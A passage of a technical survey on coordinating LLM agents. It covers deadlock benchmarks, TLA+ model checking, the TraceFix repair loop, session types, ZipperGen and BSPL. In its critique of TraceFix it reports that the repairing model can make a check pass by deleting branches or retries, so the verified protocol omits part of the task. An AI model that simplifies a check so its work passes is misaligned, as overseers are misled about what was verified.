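*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) is a follow-up with newer models. Five philosophers took turns in a shuffled order for five rounds, and the prompt warned that everybody would go hungry if each held one fork. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of 30 episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the turn-taking was different, but deadlocks still occur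 with newer models.

Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes but never ate. It still scored 0.83 on the researchers' combined measure, about as much as the best models, because the measure gave one point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals. Another model scored 1.0 without producing any readable tool calls. Even Claude Opus 4.7, which ate the most, averaged only about 2.6 meals per episode for the whole table. The most five philosophers could have eaten in five rounds was five meals, because each meal takes three turns. Tests for deadlock in agents should therefore also count completed work.

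### TLA+, PlusCal and TLC

Experiments of this kind estimate how often a fault occurs under one set of conditions. A model checker determines whether the fault can occur at all, but not how often. Lamport points out in *A High-Level View of TLA+* that TLA+ cannot express a statement such as "99% of runs end correctly".

A TLA+ specification is a single formula, usually of this form:

*Init* ∧ □[*Next*]_*vars* ∧ *Fairness*

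*Init* describes the possible starting states. *Next* describes the possible steps by relating the variables' values before and after each step. The box means "always", so every step must satisfy *Next* or leave the variables *vars* unchanged. *Fairness* lists steps that must eventually happen if they stay possible. Without it, a model can be used to find things the system does wrong, but not things it should do and never does. Many engineers leave fairness out, and Lamport advises beginners to start with the first two parts.

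Lamport expects most engineers to find it easiest to start with PlusCal, a language that looks like ordinary program code and that a translator turns into TLA+. The two booking agents look like this:

```
--algorithm Travel
variables record = "free", payment = "free";

process Flight = "flight"
begin
  F1: await record = "free";   record := "flight";
  F2: await payment = "free";  payment := "flight";
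  F3: record := "free";        payment := "free";
end process;

process Hotel = "hotel"
begin
  H1: await payment = "free";  payment := "hotel";
  H2: await record = "free";   record := "hotel";
  H3: record := "free";        payment := "free";
end process;
end algorithm;
```

The word `await` means that the step can happen only when the condition is true. Everything from one label to the next is a single step, which no other process can interrupt. Programming languages have no exact notion of a step, as Lamport argues in *The PlusCal Algorithm Language*, and a concurrent algorithm has no definite meaning without one. In TLA+, the step labelled F1 becomes:

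```
F1 == /\ pc["flight"] = "F1"
      /\ record = "free"
      /\ record' = "flight"
      /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT !["flight"] = "F2"]
      /\ payment' = payment
```

The sign `/\` means "and", and a prime marks the value after the step. The variable `pc` records which label each process has reached. The five lines mean that the flight agent is at F1, the record is free, the flight agent takes it and moves on to F2, and the payment tool stays as it was.

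Whoever writes the model chooses where to put the labels, and a wrong choice can hide a fault. If one label covered the flight agent's reading, generating and booking, no other agent could change the date between those steps, and the race from the travel example would not appear in the model. A slow generation step therefore always needs its own label.

For decisions by a language model, PlusCal has the construct `either … or`, which lets the process take any of the listed branches.

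TLC, the model checker for TLA+, searches the states as follows:

1. It puts the starting states in a queue.
2. It takes the first state from the queue and checks the safety properties there.
3. It computes every possible next state. If there is none, it reports a deadlock.
4. It adds the states it has not seen before to the end of the queue, and notes which state each one came from.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty. If it finds an error, it follows its notes back to the start and prints the run.

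The PlusCal translator adds a step that changes nothing and is possible only when every process has finished, so that TLC doesn't report a finished system as deadlocked. For the code above, TLC reports a two-step run in which each agent takes its first lock. Lamport and colleagues state that TLC's counterexample to a safety property is always as short as possible, which helps a reader see the cause.

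A counterexample is also useful as a test. On the processor project that found about 70 errors in its specification, engineers converted TLC's counterexamples into inputs for a hardware simulator and found four errors in the design or its implementation. Agent developers can similarly force a test system to follow the order of steps in a counterexample. If a model has too many states to search, TLC can follow randomly chosen runs instead, but this doesn't guarantee that it checks every reachable state. Lamport, in *TLA+ Tools*, lists an alternative, Apalache, which uses a constraint solver and can be faster for models with many conditions on whole numbers.

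### From a task description to a checked protocol

Writing such a model takes skill that many agent developers lack. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, have a language model write it and use TLC's counterexamples to correct the result. Their system works in seven steps:

1. **Topology.** The model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiments, reads a description of the task in plain English. It lists the agents, the shared locks and counters, and the one-way channels between agents, with the messages each channel can carry. An ordinary program rejects a list that contains mistakes, such as a channel to an agent that doesn't exist.
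2. **Agent code.** The model writes a PlusCal process for each agent, with `either … or` wherever an agent has a decision to make.
3. **Check.** TLC looks for deadlocks, locks with two holders, locks that nobody released by the end, and messages that nobody read by the end.
4. **Counterexample.** If TLC finds a fault, it prints the run that leads to it.
5. **Repair.** The model receives the run, the topology and the code, and edits the code. TLC then checks the new version.
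6. **Prompts.** Once TLC finds no fault, TraceFix copies each agent's PlusCal code into that agent's instructions.
7. **Monitor.** While the agents run, a monitor rejects any message or lock operation that the topology does not list. It doesn't check whether the operation comes at the right time.

One of the hardest test tasks was the production of a long survey paper. Four researchers each cover a subtopic, a data analyst makes the figures, a reviewer comments, and an editor assembles the paper. The topology has seven agents, six locks and 17 channels. TLC found a deadlock in the first version and printed a run of 97 steps, which ends like this:

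1. The data analyst handles one request from each of the four researchers and finishes.
2. The reviewer asks researcher D for a revision.
3. Researcher D goes back to the start of its loop and sends the analyst another request.
4. Nobody reads the request. Researcher D waits for figures from the analyst, the reviewer waits for researcher D, and the editor waits for the reviewer.

The chain of waits ends at an agent that has already left rather than forming a circle, so a lock order would not have helped. TLC still found the fault because it checks for any state without a next step, whatever the cause. It returns the shortest run it can find, so a test much shorter than 97 steps could not have exposed the problem.

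The first repair changed the model so that the analyst accepted requests from any researcher in any order and finished only when all four had reported being done. The reviewer turned out to have the same weakness, since it counted approvals and left when it reached the expected number. The second repair replaced the count with a "done" flag for each researcher. TLC then searched 7.7 million states and found no fault.

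### Results of the design stage

Xia and colleagues wrote 48 tasks in 16 families, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version. The first draft passed in 30 tasks (62.5%), and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. First drafts passed in 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. TLC took less than a minute to check each protocol that passed, and usually less than a second.

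Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. In six of them, a central agent finished too early, like the analyst in the survey task. In seven, an agent committed itself to one message before it knew which would arrive. The lead agent in the travel system could have this fault:

```
Commits first:  W: either  A: await flightMail /= <<>>;
                   or      B: await hotelMail /= <<>>;
                   end either;

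Waits first:    W: either  await flightMail /= <<>>;
                   or      await hotelMail /= <<>>;
                   end either;
```

The condition `/= <<>>` means the mailbox is not empty. In the upper version, the labels A and B turn the choice and the wait into separate steps. The lead agent can choose the flight agent's mailbox and then wait there forever, even though the hotel agent's message has arrived. In the lower version, it can choose a branch only if the branch's mailbox contains a message. The processes `Early` and `Late` in the process calculus model differ in the same way. Some of these seven cases may have been slips in writing PlusCal rather than flaws in the plan, but such slips still matter because the same code goes into the agent's instructions.

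Of the remaining nine repair attempts, five followed searches that took too long, three followed syntax errors, and one followed an unread message.

### Four ways to run the agents

To find out whether the checked protocols help in practice, Xia and colleagues ran all 48 tasks in simulation with four kinds of runtime, the software that carries out the agents' actions:

- The **monitored** runtime works as in step 7 above. Agents follow the protocol from their instructions, and the monitor rejects operations outside the topology.
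- The **mediator** carries out all lock and message operations on the agents' behalf, so they can't violate the protocol.
- The **prompt-only** runtime gives agents the same tools and protocol instructions, but does not check operations against the topology.
- The **chat-only** runtime gives agents a shared chat room and no locks, channels or protocol.

They used two models, GPT-5 mini and the weaker GPT-5 nano, and injected zero, one or two tool failures. With three repetitions of each combination, this came to 3,456 runs. The results for GPT-5 mini were:

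| Runtime | Runs that met every objective | Average share of objectives met | Deadlock or livelock | Tool calls that hit a resource in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 81.5% | 89.4% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Prompt-only | 69.7% | 86.2% | 21.1% | 7.3% |
| Mediator | 44.7% | 78.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Chat-only | 29.3% | 75.0% | 32.6% | 61.2% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks and livelocks, yet it completed barely half as many runs as the monitored runtime. Xia and colleagues attribute this to unexpected tool failures. If the hotel's booking site returns an error that the protocol has no branch for, an agent under the monitor can try another site, because the monitor restricts only messages and locks. The mediator can't adapt, so the run ends without a deadlock but with the hotel unbooked. Two thirds of the runs included at least one injected failure, so the test put a lot of weight on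 this weakness. With more reliable tools, or a protocol with more branches for errors, the mediator might do better.

With GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points under the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two runtimes. Xia and colleagues credit the checked protocol with halving the loss. But agents in the prompt-only runtime had instructions from the same protocol and still lost about twice as much, so it was the enforcement that protected the weaker model.

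To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers ran a separate test on 15 tasks, comparing a protocol that had failed TLC's check with one that had passed, both in the monitored runtime. With 135 runs on each side, deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% of runs (about 42) to 14.1% (about 19), and the average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was largest when tools failed, since a failure sends agents into the retry loops where many of the faults lie. The test is good evidence that repairing a faulty protocol helps, but it doesn't measure the benefit for an average task, because most first drafts had no fault to repair.

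One of the paired tasks shows how a fault can stay hidden. Several developers work on the same code, and a program called a CI runner builds and tests it. In the failed protocol, a developer could hold the code repository and wait for the build server while the CI runner held the build server and waited for the repository. TLC proved that the agents could reach this deadlock, which is the same as the one in the travel example. Yet none of the nine runs with the failed protocol ended in deadlock or livelock. With two injected failures, agents using the failed protocol met only 71% of the objectives, compared with 100% for the repaired version, but something other than a permanent deadlock must have caused the shortfall. Unlike the repair in the travel example, this one stops the developer from taking the build server at all, which removes the hold-and-wait condition.

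Designing a checked protocol took about ten minutes and $4.33 per task on average. Each monitored run took 93 seconds and cost $0.19, while a single agent doing all the work in sequence took 304 seconds and cost $0.10. At those rates, three runs save enough time to make up for the design time, but the protocol never saves money because each run costs more. The case for TraceFix therefore rests on speed or on a need for separate agents.

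Some systems can avoid locks. Coding agents can each work on their own copy of the files, and tasks with a fixed order can run in sequence. Xia and colleagues recommend locks and channels when neither option works, for example when several agents need the same laboratory instrument.

### What a TraceFix check leaves open

TraceFix limits each channel to three unread messages by default, which keeps the number of states finite. Xia and colleagues write that TLC reports a longer queue as a fault. If so, a protocol that passes never needs a longer queue, and raising the limit can't reveal anything new. They raised it to five and seven for the five hard tasks with the most channels. Four passed every time, as this reasoning predicts. The fifth, a manufacturing task, timed out at every limit, including three. They also report lowering the limit to make slow searches finish, but that would not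 shrink a successful search if the limit only triggered an error. Anyone who uses the method should therefore check whether a full queue raises an error or makes the sender wait, because if the sender waits, the model leaves out runs that could occur in the real system.

TraceFix doesn't check liveness properties, such as whether a task ever finishes, because a reviewer may legitimately reject a paper any number of times. A protocol therefore passes even if the reviewer and a researcher exchange revisions forever, or if one philosopher never gets to eat. A limit on the number of revisions would give TLC a safety property to check instead, but TLC would have to explore more states.

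TLC checks the full sequence of steps, but the monitor checks only whether each operation is on the list. An agent that takes two permitted locks in the wrong order can therefore bring back a deadlock that the repair had removed. Xia and colleagues attribute the 8.8% of runs that got stuck under the monitor to this gap, and propose to close it by tracking which step each agent has reached. That would probably help, but it may not prevent every stuck run. The mediator prevented protocol violations, yet 4.5% of its runs still ended in deadlock or livelock. Some of those may be livelocks, which TLC was not used to check for.

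**Repairs that remove parts of the task.** When a search takes too long, the model can make it finish by removing branches or retries from the PlusCal code, but TLC then checks a simpler protocol than the task needs. In some cases, the simulated agents still retried after failures but the checked protocol did not, so the guarantee did not cover those retries. In the paired test, protocols with this kind of repair showed mixed results, and one did no better than its failed version. This makes it less impressive that all 48 tasks passed, because a protocol can be free of the faults TLC looked for and still leave out part of the task. A reviewer should compare each repaired protocol with the original task description, especially if the repair followed a timeout.

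The same group wrote the benchmark, and only one model designed the protocols, so it is still unknown how well the method works with other models or on other people's tasks.

### Designing a lock order and acting without one

Nine of the 48 tasks involved locks but no messages. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a correct protocol for all nine on the first attempt, usually by having every agent take locks in alphabetical order. One was the dining philosophers problem with seven philosophers, which has 867,000 states. Claude Opus 4.5, the model's predecessor, deadlocked in 55% of DPBench episodes with five philosophers.

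The two models are different versions, but the difference in their tasks matters more. The designer sees the whole table and writes one rule for everybody, while a philosopher sees only two forks and has to guess what its neighbours will do. Good reasoning isn't enough if the neighbours all reason the same way. When DPBench's prompt supplied a rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in none of 20 episodes, down from a rate of 90%. Such a small sample is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, so it is still worth having the lock software reject requests that come in the wrong order.

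Developers should therefore choose the lock order when they design the system, check it, and give it to every agent, rather than leaving agents to negotiate at run time. The check is needed because the same model that ordered locks correctly in nine pure locking tasks produced the repository deadlock, a circular wait, once messages and retries were involved. Most of the faults TLC found concerned messages, for which there is no equally simple rule. Session types address many of these message faults by deriving each agent's part from one description of the whole exchange.

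## Deriving each agent's program from one global protocol

TraceFix starts with a program for each agent and searches their combined runs for faults. Session types start instead with one global description of the protocol and derive each agent's part from it, so each send in one part has a matching receive in another.

### From a global type to local types

*A Synthetic Reconstruction of Multiparty Session Types* (Castro-Perez, Ferreira and Jongmans, 2025) describes the classical method. The developer writes a global type, which lists the messages between all participants, and projects it onto each participant to get that participant's local type. A type checker then compares each participant's program with its local type. If all the programs pass, only messages that the protocol allows can occur, and the exchange can't get stuck.

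The notation is compact:

- `p → q : m(T). G` means that *p* sends *q* a message *m* with data of type *T*, and the exchange continues as *G*.
- Braces list alternatives, and the sender chooses one.
- In a local type, `q ⊕ {…}` means "choose one of these messages and send it to *q*".
- `p & {…}` means "wait for one of these messages from *p*".

Here is a first attempt at the travel example, in which the agents pass the trip details in messages and do not read a shared record:

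```
lead → flight : find(Trip).
flight → lead : { booked(Ref). lead → hotel : book(Trip).
                               hotel → lead : { booked(Ref). end

refused. end }
                  none. end }
```

To project the type onto the hotel agent, we keep only the messages that it sends or receives. The hotel agent must wait for a request and reply to it if the flight agent answers `booked`, but has nothing to do if the answer is `none`. The flight agent sends its answer only to the lead agent, so the hotel agent can't tell which case it is in. It may wait forever if it waits, and if it stops, a request may arrive after it has left, as happened to the data analyst in TraceFix's survey task. The projection is therefore undefined.

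The remedy is to tell the hotel agent, by changing the last line to `none. lead → hotel : stop. end`. Now all three projections exist:

```
Lead   = flight ⊕ find(Trip).
         flight & { booked(Ref). hotel ⊕ book(Trip).
                                 hotel & { booked(Ref). end

refused. end }
                    none. hotel ⊕ stop. end }

Flight = lead & find(Trip). lead ⊕ { booked(Ref). end
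                                     none. end }

Hotel  = lead & { book(Trip). lead ⊕ { booked(Ref). end

refused. end }
                  stop. end }
```

The exchange has three complete runs: find–none–stop, find–booked–book–booked and find–booked–book–refused. In each, every message goes to an agent that is ready to receive it.

In the last run, the traveller has a flight but no hotel. The types allow this because they describe the message exchange, not what the traveller wants. If the flight agent should cancel in that case, the lead agent must send it `keep` or `cancel` after the hotel agent answers. Every agent whose next step depends on a choice has to learn which option was chosen.

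How the hotel agent may learn which branch was chosen depends on the version of projection. The original method requires a participant outside a choice to behave identically in every branch, so it would reject even the corrected travel protocol. Most later papers use "full projection", which lets the hotel agent distinguish the branches by the first message it receives. Alceste Scalas and Nobuko Yoshida found that full projection does not guarantee a consistency condition on the local types that the standard safety proof relies on. They proposed running a model checker on the local types together, but the combined number of states can grow exponentially with the number of participants.

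Castro-Perez and colleagues avoid both problems by checking each program directly against the global type, without local types. Their method handles all four protocols in a benchmark that Scalas and Yoshida introduced because the classical approach fails on them, and they checked their theorems in the proof assistant Agda. But the method assumes that a sender waits until the receiver is ready, whereas most agent systems put messages in a queue. Stutz, in a doctoral thesis on the same problem, calls session-type projection "efficient but brittle". A projection tool may reject a sensible protocol, and the developer then has to work out which message is missing.

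### ZipperGen: a language in which projection always works

Bollig and colleagues designed their workflow language, which treats model calls as opaque functions, so that projection never fails. ZipperGen is its Python implementation. The language has six constructs:

| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | Do nothing |
| msg A(x) → B(y) | A sends *x* to B, which stores it as *y* |
| act A : y = f(x) | A runs *f* by itself and stores the result as *y* |
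| P₁ ; P₂ | P₁, followed by P₂ |
| if c@B then P₁ else P₂ | B alone evaluates *c* and chooses the branch |
| while c@B do P₁ exit P₂ | B alone decides whether to repeat P₁ or to leave through P₂ |

The opaque functions appear as actions alongside ordinary code. The sign @B marks agent B as the owner of a branch or loop, the one agent whose data determine what happens next.

Each pair of agents has a separate first-in, first-out (FIFO) queue in each direction, and a sender continues without waiting for the receiver. In P₁; P₂, an agent moves on to P₂ as soon as it has finished its own part of P₁, even if other agents haven't finished theirs.

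Projecting a message puts a send in the sender's program, a receive in the receiver's and nothing in any other agent's. An action appears only in the program of the agent that performs it. For a branch or loop, the owner evaluates the condition and sends the result to every other agent that appears anywhere inside the construct, and each of them waits for this control message before continuing. Control messages carry a tag of a type that ordinary messages can't use, so an agent can't mistake them for data.

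The first attempt at the travel protocol, which blocked session-type projection, works here without an explicit `stop`:

```
msg Lead(trip) → Flight(trip);
act Flight : (ref, found) = search(trip);
if found@Flight then
    msg Flight(ref) → Lead(ref);
    msg Lead(trip) → Hotel(trip);
    act Hotel : answer = reserve(trip);
    msg Hotel(answer) → Lead(answer)
else ε
```

The hotel agent's part becomes:

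```
if found ← Flight
then recv trip ← Lead;
     act answer = reserve(trip);
     send answer → Lead
else ε
```

### An early result and a loop of private length

Bollig and colleagues use two examples to show why agents need the control messages. One is a workflow with a Planner, a human Reviewer, an Executor and an Orchestrator. The Planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If it does, the Planner sends it to the Reviewer, who sends a critique to the Orchestrator. In either case, the Planner also sends the plan to the Executor, which sends its result to the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator combines the result with the critique, if there is one.

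Suppose each agent simply polls its queues and takes the first message it finds. This run is possible:

1. The Planner sends the plan to the Reviewer and then to the Executor.
2. The Executor finishes quickly and sends its result.
3. The Orchestrator takes the result from its queue.
4. The Reviewer opens the plan and starts reading.

The workflow has no complete run in which the Orchestrator takes the result before the critique, so this run can't finish correctly. A strict Orchestrator gets stuck. A more tolerant one might conclude that nobody is reviewing the plan and finish with the default critique, "no review", before the real critique arrives.

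ZipperGen makes the Planner send its decision to the Reviewer and the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator's projected program is:

```
(if reviewing ← Planner
 then recv critique ← Reviewer
 else ε);
recv result ← Executor;
act summary = finalize(critique, result)
```

If the Executor's result arrives early, it now stays in the Executor's queue to the Orchestrator until the Orchestrator has received the critique. The Executor gets no control message because it does the same thing in both branches.

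This workflow doesn't make the Executor wait for the review. If the plan is to pay for a hotel, the payment may go through before the Reviewer has read the plan. A developer who wants approval first has to write the workflow so that the plan is sent to the Executor after the Reviewer answers, and projection then preserves that order.

The other example is a loop:

```
while again@A do
    act A : again = toss();
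    act B : n = step()
exit ε
```

Agent A tosses a coin in every round and stops when it shows tails. Agent B must perform one step per round, but A sends it no data, and only A sees the coin. No program for B can determine the number of rounds without some signal from A. Projection adds this signal by having A send B "continue" at the start of each round and "exit" when the loop ends. So a method that accepts every workflow in this language must sometimes add messages.

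### The deadlock theorem and its limits

The main theorem is that projection neither adds nor loses behaviour. If we delete the control messages from any complete run of the projected agents, we get a run of the original workflow, and we can get every run of the workflow this way. Freedom from deadlock means that every partial run of the projected agents can be extended to a complete one.

The difficult part of the proof is sequential composition, written P₁; P₂, because some agents may already be sending P₂ messages while others are still working on P₁. The "Zipper lemma" shows that the slower agents can always finish P₁ in a way that fits whatever the faster ones have done in P₂. The proof assistant Lean has checked all the results.

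The theorem guarantees only that a run can be extended, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will finish. It covers finite runs and assumes that every loop eventually ends. If the hotel agent's model call never returns, the lead agent waits forever, yet the theorem still holds because the call could have returned. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts for future work. The project's website, ZipperGen, now lists run-time guards for stale messages as a feature, but the published theorem does not cover them.

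ZipperGen stores messages, decisions and action results in a database. After a restart, the workflow replays this history and then continues, so a traveller who has already approved a booking doesn't have to approve it again.

### Workflows that a model writes at run time

A developer doesn't always know in advance how to divide a task, so ZipperGen can have a language model write a workflow while the system is running. The model receives the task, the input values, the names of the available workers, the rules of the workflow language and a list of permitted actions. It returns a global workflow, which ZipperGen parses, type-checks, projects and runs. By default the model may use only straight sequences of the listed actions, but the developer can also allow branches, loops or new actions.

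The theorem applies to every well-typed workflow, whether a person or a model wrote it. Writing one workflow is also easier for the model than writing a separate program for each worker, because the model doesn't have to match sends with receives. The new workflow can't read its caller's variables and returns a single value, but its tool calls can still change the outside world.

Bollig and colleagues tested this by having models distribute the calculation (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − *x*) over three calculator agents, with *x* equal to 2 or 3. For *x* = 3, the last term divides by zero, and the instructions defined the whole result as 0. Each model had five runs for each value of *x*, with up to eight attempts per run, and received the error message after each rejected attempt.

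| Model | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted within eight | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B and 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 28 accepted workflows ran to the end, but only 22 gave the right number. The other six treated only the fraction as 0 and returned −10. GPT-4.1 wrote valid workflows every time but still got four of the five division-by-zero runs wrong. The test is small and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about current models. A stronger model could still write a workflow that coordinates the agents correctly but computes the wrong answer, though perhaps less often.

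### What the control messages cost

Each decision costs one control message for every other agent inside the branch or loop. A loop with *m* other agents that runs for *r* rounds therefore needs

*m*(*r* + 1)

control messages, including the final "exit". With two other agents and ten rounds, that is 22. In another of the researchers' examples, two models exchange verdicts on a medical diagnosis until they agree or reach a limit. Each round has three ordinary messages and one control message.

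If there is a flight, the travel protocol needs four messages with session types and six with ZipperGen, because in the session-type version the hotel agent can already tell which branch it is in from the lead agent's request. If there is no flight, both versions need three.

These messages contain only a truth value and a tag and need no model call, so they add almost no overhead compared with the agents' own work. The waiting may matter more, because the hotel agent can't begin anything inside the branch until the flight agent has finished its search and decided. If the hotel agent could usefully look up prices in the meantime, the developer should put that action before the `if`.

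Other designs send more or fewer control messages. *Mechanizing Choreographic Programs and Hoare Logic with State Transformers* (August 2026) sends each decision to all other processes, including those that do not need it. *Two Sides of the Same Proof* (2026) uses a more flexible projection that handles some global programs without the extra messages the standard method would need.

### Races, probabilities and self-interest

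ZipperGen requires every choice to have an owner, but some choices depend on timing and have no owner. Suppose the flight agent and the hotel agent both need the payment tool, which should serve whichever request arrives first. Neither agent determines which request that is, and the tool can't determine it before a request arrives.

*Mech* (Qin, Peressotti and Montesi, 2026) covers this case. It presents a theory of choreographic programming, in which one global program is compiled into a program for each participant. The theory includes a choice operator that the first message to arrive can resolve. In one example, a doctor is waiting for an X-ray and a blood test. If the X-ray comes first, the doctor decides on surgery at once, but if the blood test comes first, the doctor waits for the X-ray. In ZipperGen's review workflow, by contrast, an early result always stays in the queue.

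The theory takes more than 40,000 lines of Lean. Qin and colleagues took the rules for this kind of choice from a standard textbook and, while formalising them, found that the rules allowed deadlocks and did not match the compiled programs. They replaced the rules and proved that the new ones are free from deadlock. Mech covers only synchronous communication, so its theorems don't apply directly to agents that exchange messages through queues.

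Acclavio, Manara and Montesi (2025) proved in *Formulas as Processes, Deadlock-Freedom as Choreographies* that, among processes without recursion, a global description can express exactly those that are free from both races and deadlocks. The competition for the payment tool is a race in their sense, so it falls outside that theorem.

Some session types attach probabilities to choices. A deadlock that follows one model error in a thousand may be tolerable for a search agent and unacceptable for a payment agent, but ordinary session types don't distinguish the two cases. In *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types*, Junge, Lee and colleagues (2027) start from local types without a global one. They assign probabilities to random choices and leave choices that depend on data open. Their tool, Prose, translates the types into a model for the probabilistic model checker PRISM, which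 calculates the lowest probability that the system avoids deadlock across all possible schedules and outcomes of the open choices.

In their main example, a worker moves a counter up or down. Each switch to "down" causes a deadlock with probability 0.1, and each switch to "up" ends the job successfully with probability 0.2. Let *D* be the chance of avoiding deadlock just before a switch to "down", and *U* the chance just before a switch to "up". If the worker keeps switching, then

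*D* = 0.9*U* and *U* = 0.2 + 0.8*D*

which gives *D* = 9/14, or about 64%. This is the bound that the researchers report. The counter can take infinitely many values, but the types ignore its value, so the model stays finite.

For language-model agents, the probabilities would have to come from measurements. If the hotel agent returned an unreadable answer in 2% of tests, the checker could calculate how that failure rate affects the whole system. The result would hold only while the rate stayed at 2%, and a new model version or unusual requests could change the rate.

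Agents that belong to different people may also choose strategically. A hotel's agent might refuse a booking because it expects a better offer tomorrow, leaving the traveller without a room even though the protocol worked as designed. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) proposes a choreographic language for agents that act on behalf of users in such open settings. It treats the exchange as a game and the choices as moves by self-interested players. The abstract of a June workshop talk, also titled *Pact* (PLDI, 2026), describes a preliminary solver that computes decision policies for players of limited rationality. A designer could use such an analysis to find out whether a permitted refusal is also the profitable choice. Unlike ZipperGen's theorem, the analysis requires knowing what each party wants.

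### Fixing information instead of order

Amit Chopra, Samuel Christie and Munindar Singh reject the idea of a global message order altogether. In their view, a protocol should state what information an agent needs before it may send a message, and leave everything else open. Singh's language BSPL works this way. Leaving out refusals, the travel example could look like this:

```
Trip {
  roles Lead, Flight, Hotel
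  parameters out ID key, out date, out ticket, out room

  Lead → Flight : Find[out ID, out date]
  Flight → Lead : Ticket[in ID, in date, out ticket]
  Lead → Hotel  : Book[in ID, in date, in ticket, out stars]
  Hotel → Lead  : Room[in ID, in date, in stars, out room]
}
```

The word `in` means that the sender must already know the value, and `out` means that the sender sets it with this message. The order of the lines has no effect. The lead agent can't send `Book` before it has a ticket, because the `Book` line includes `in ticket`. If the developer deletes `in ticket` from the `Book` line, the lead agent can ask for the room at any time after sending `Find`, and the two bookings can proceed in parallel.

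For each `ID`, a parameter can have only one value, so the lead agent can't give the flight agent 14 June and the hotel agent 21 June for the same trip. The session types above would allow this, since both dates are valid data of type `Trip`.

Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019), in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, compare BSPL with four other languages, including Scribble, the best-known practical language based on session types. They make several criticisms of Scribble:

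- **Concurrent messages.** After a buyer requests an item, payment and shipment should be able to happen in either order or cross in transit. Scribble has to present this as a choice between two orders. If the buyer chooses to wait for the goods, the seller doesn't know it, so Scribble rejects the protocol.
- **Blocked messages.** A buyer sends an acceptance to the seller and then instructs a bank, which transfers the money. The transfer can reach the seller first. FIFO queues don't prevent this, because the two messages travel on different channels. Scribble makes the seller ignore the transfer until the acceptance arrives, even if the seller could already use it.
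- **Data.** Scribble checks that a message contains text, say, but not which text. A seller can answer a request for figs with an offer of jam.
- **Repeated exchanges.** A Scribble loop completes one request and its offer before the next begins, so a buyer can't have two requests open at once.

The criticism of blocked messages also applies to ZipperGen, which holds back the Executor's early result. In the researchers' summary, BSPL meets all seven criteria. Scribble fully meets one, support for asynchronous messages, and partly meets two. But the criteria come from an architecture that assumes independent parties and no message ordering, the conditions Singh designed BSPL for. The three researchers also acknowledge that Scribble might do better in a comparison of what each language can verify, and that it has implementations in Java and Python.

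Later tools make the information-based approach easier to use. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, present a checker called Tango. The purchase protocol has 12 complete orders of sending and receiving, but Tango needs to examine only one because the others are equivalent to it. When Chopra et al. introduced an error that let the buyer's payment and the seller's shipment both set the parameter `paid`, Tango reported that two agents could set it at the same time, and that the protocol could never finish because no message set `status`. Unlike a ZipperGen workflow, a BSPL protocol can contain such faults, so the developer has to run the check.

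An adapter called Kiko tracks the information each agent has and lists the messages that agent can currently send. This suits language models, which can choose a message from the list and fill in its blanks. Joshi, Singh and Chopra built such agents in *Ahoy*, where a language model selects a protocol and carries it out. *Strabo* (2026) describes a similar adapter that also reports to the agent when its action fails because of a conflicting action. Kiko doesn't need a reliable network, because late or repeated messages do no harm. If a message may be lost, a companion tool called Mandrake can resend it, for example by sending a daily reminder up to five times.

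Defenders of session types can answer much of this. Making the seller wait for the acceptance does not lose the transfer, and the developer no longer has to write code for every possible order of arrival. An extension of Scribble checks the values in messages as well as their types. The types of Junge and colleagues let a participant wait for messages from several senders at once, and Bollig and colleagues plan to relax the order in which an agent receives messages. A designer can also let payment and shipment cross by splitting each party into two participants, one for money and one for goods, but these need extra messages whenever one depends on the other. *Concordat* (2026) brings the list of permitted moves to session types by changing which tools the model is offered at each turn.

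The dependence on FIFO queues is harder to address, though it matters less inside a single system. ZipperGen runs all its agents in one program and supplies the queues itself. Between separate systems, a developer can't assume that messages will be handled in the order they were sent, even on a single MCP connection. A projected program could rely on that order only if the agents numbered their messages or waited for each reply before sending the next message.

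BSPL also has difficulty with changes. No agent can change a value once it is set, so moving the trip to 21 June requires adding a version number, as a second key, to every message about the trip. The flight agent's booking for 14 June would then be marked as version 1, but it could still go ahead after version 2 exists. To prevent that, the designer has to add a message that closes one version before another can take effect. Projection is less work for a team that controls all its agents and needs mostly fixed sequences. BSPL is better when the agents belong to different organisations and the network may delay, reorder or lose their messages.

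## Finding and preventing races on shared state

Session types and ZipperGen control the messages that agents send each other. Agents that share a record can interfere without exchanging any messages, so a correct protocol doesn't protect the record.

### Lost updates

Suppose the trip record contains the total spent so far, which is €0. The flight agent adds €300 and the hotel agent adds €200. Each agent reads the total, adds its own amount and writes the result. Two agents with two steps each have 4!/(2!)² = 6 interleavings:

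| Order of steps | Final total |
|---|---|
| Flight reads, flight writes, hotel reads, hotel writes | €500 |
| Hotel reads, hotel writes, flight reads, flight writes | €500 |
| Flight reads, hotel reads, flight writes, hotel writes | €200 |
| Hotel reads, flight reads, flight writes, hotel writes | €200 |
| Flight reads, hotel reads, hotel writes, flight writes | €300 |
| Hotel reads, flight reads, hotel writes, flight writes | €300 |

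Four of the six possible interleavings of two agents' reads and writes lose a change. The total is right only if one agent writes before the other reads. For *n* agents, only *n*! of the (2*n*)!/2^*n* interleavings keep every change, which is 6 of 90 for three agents and 24 of 2,520 for four.

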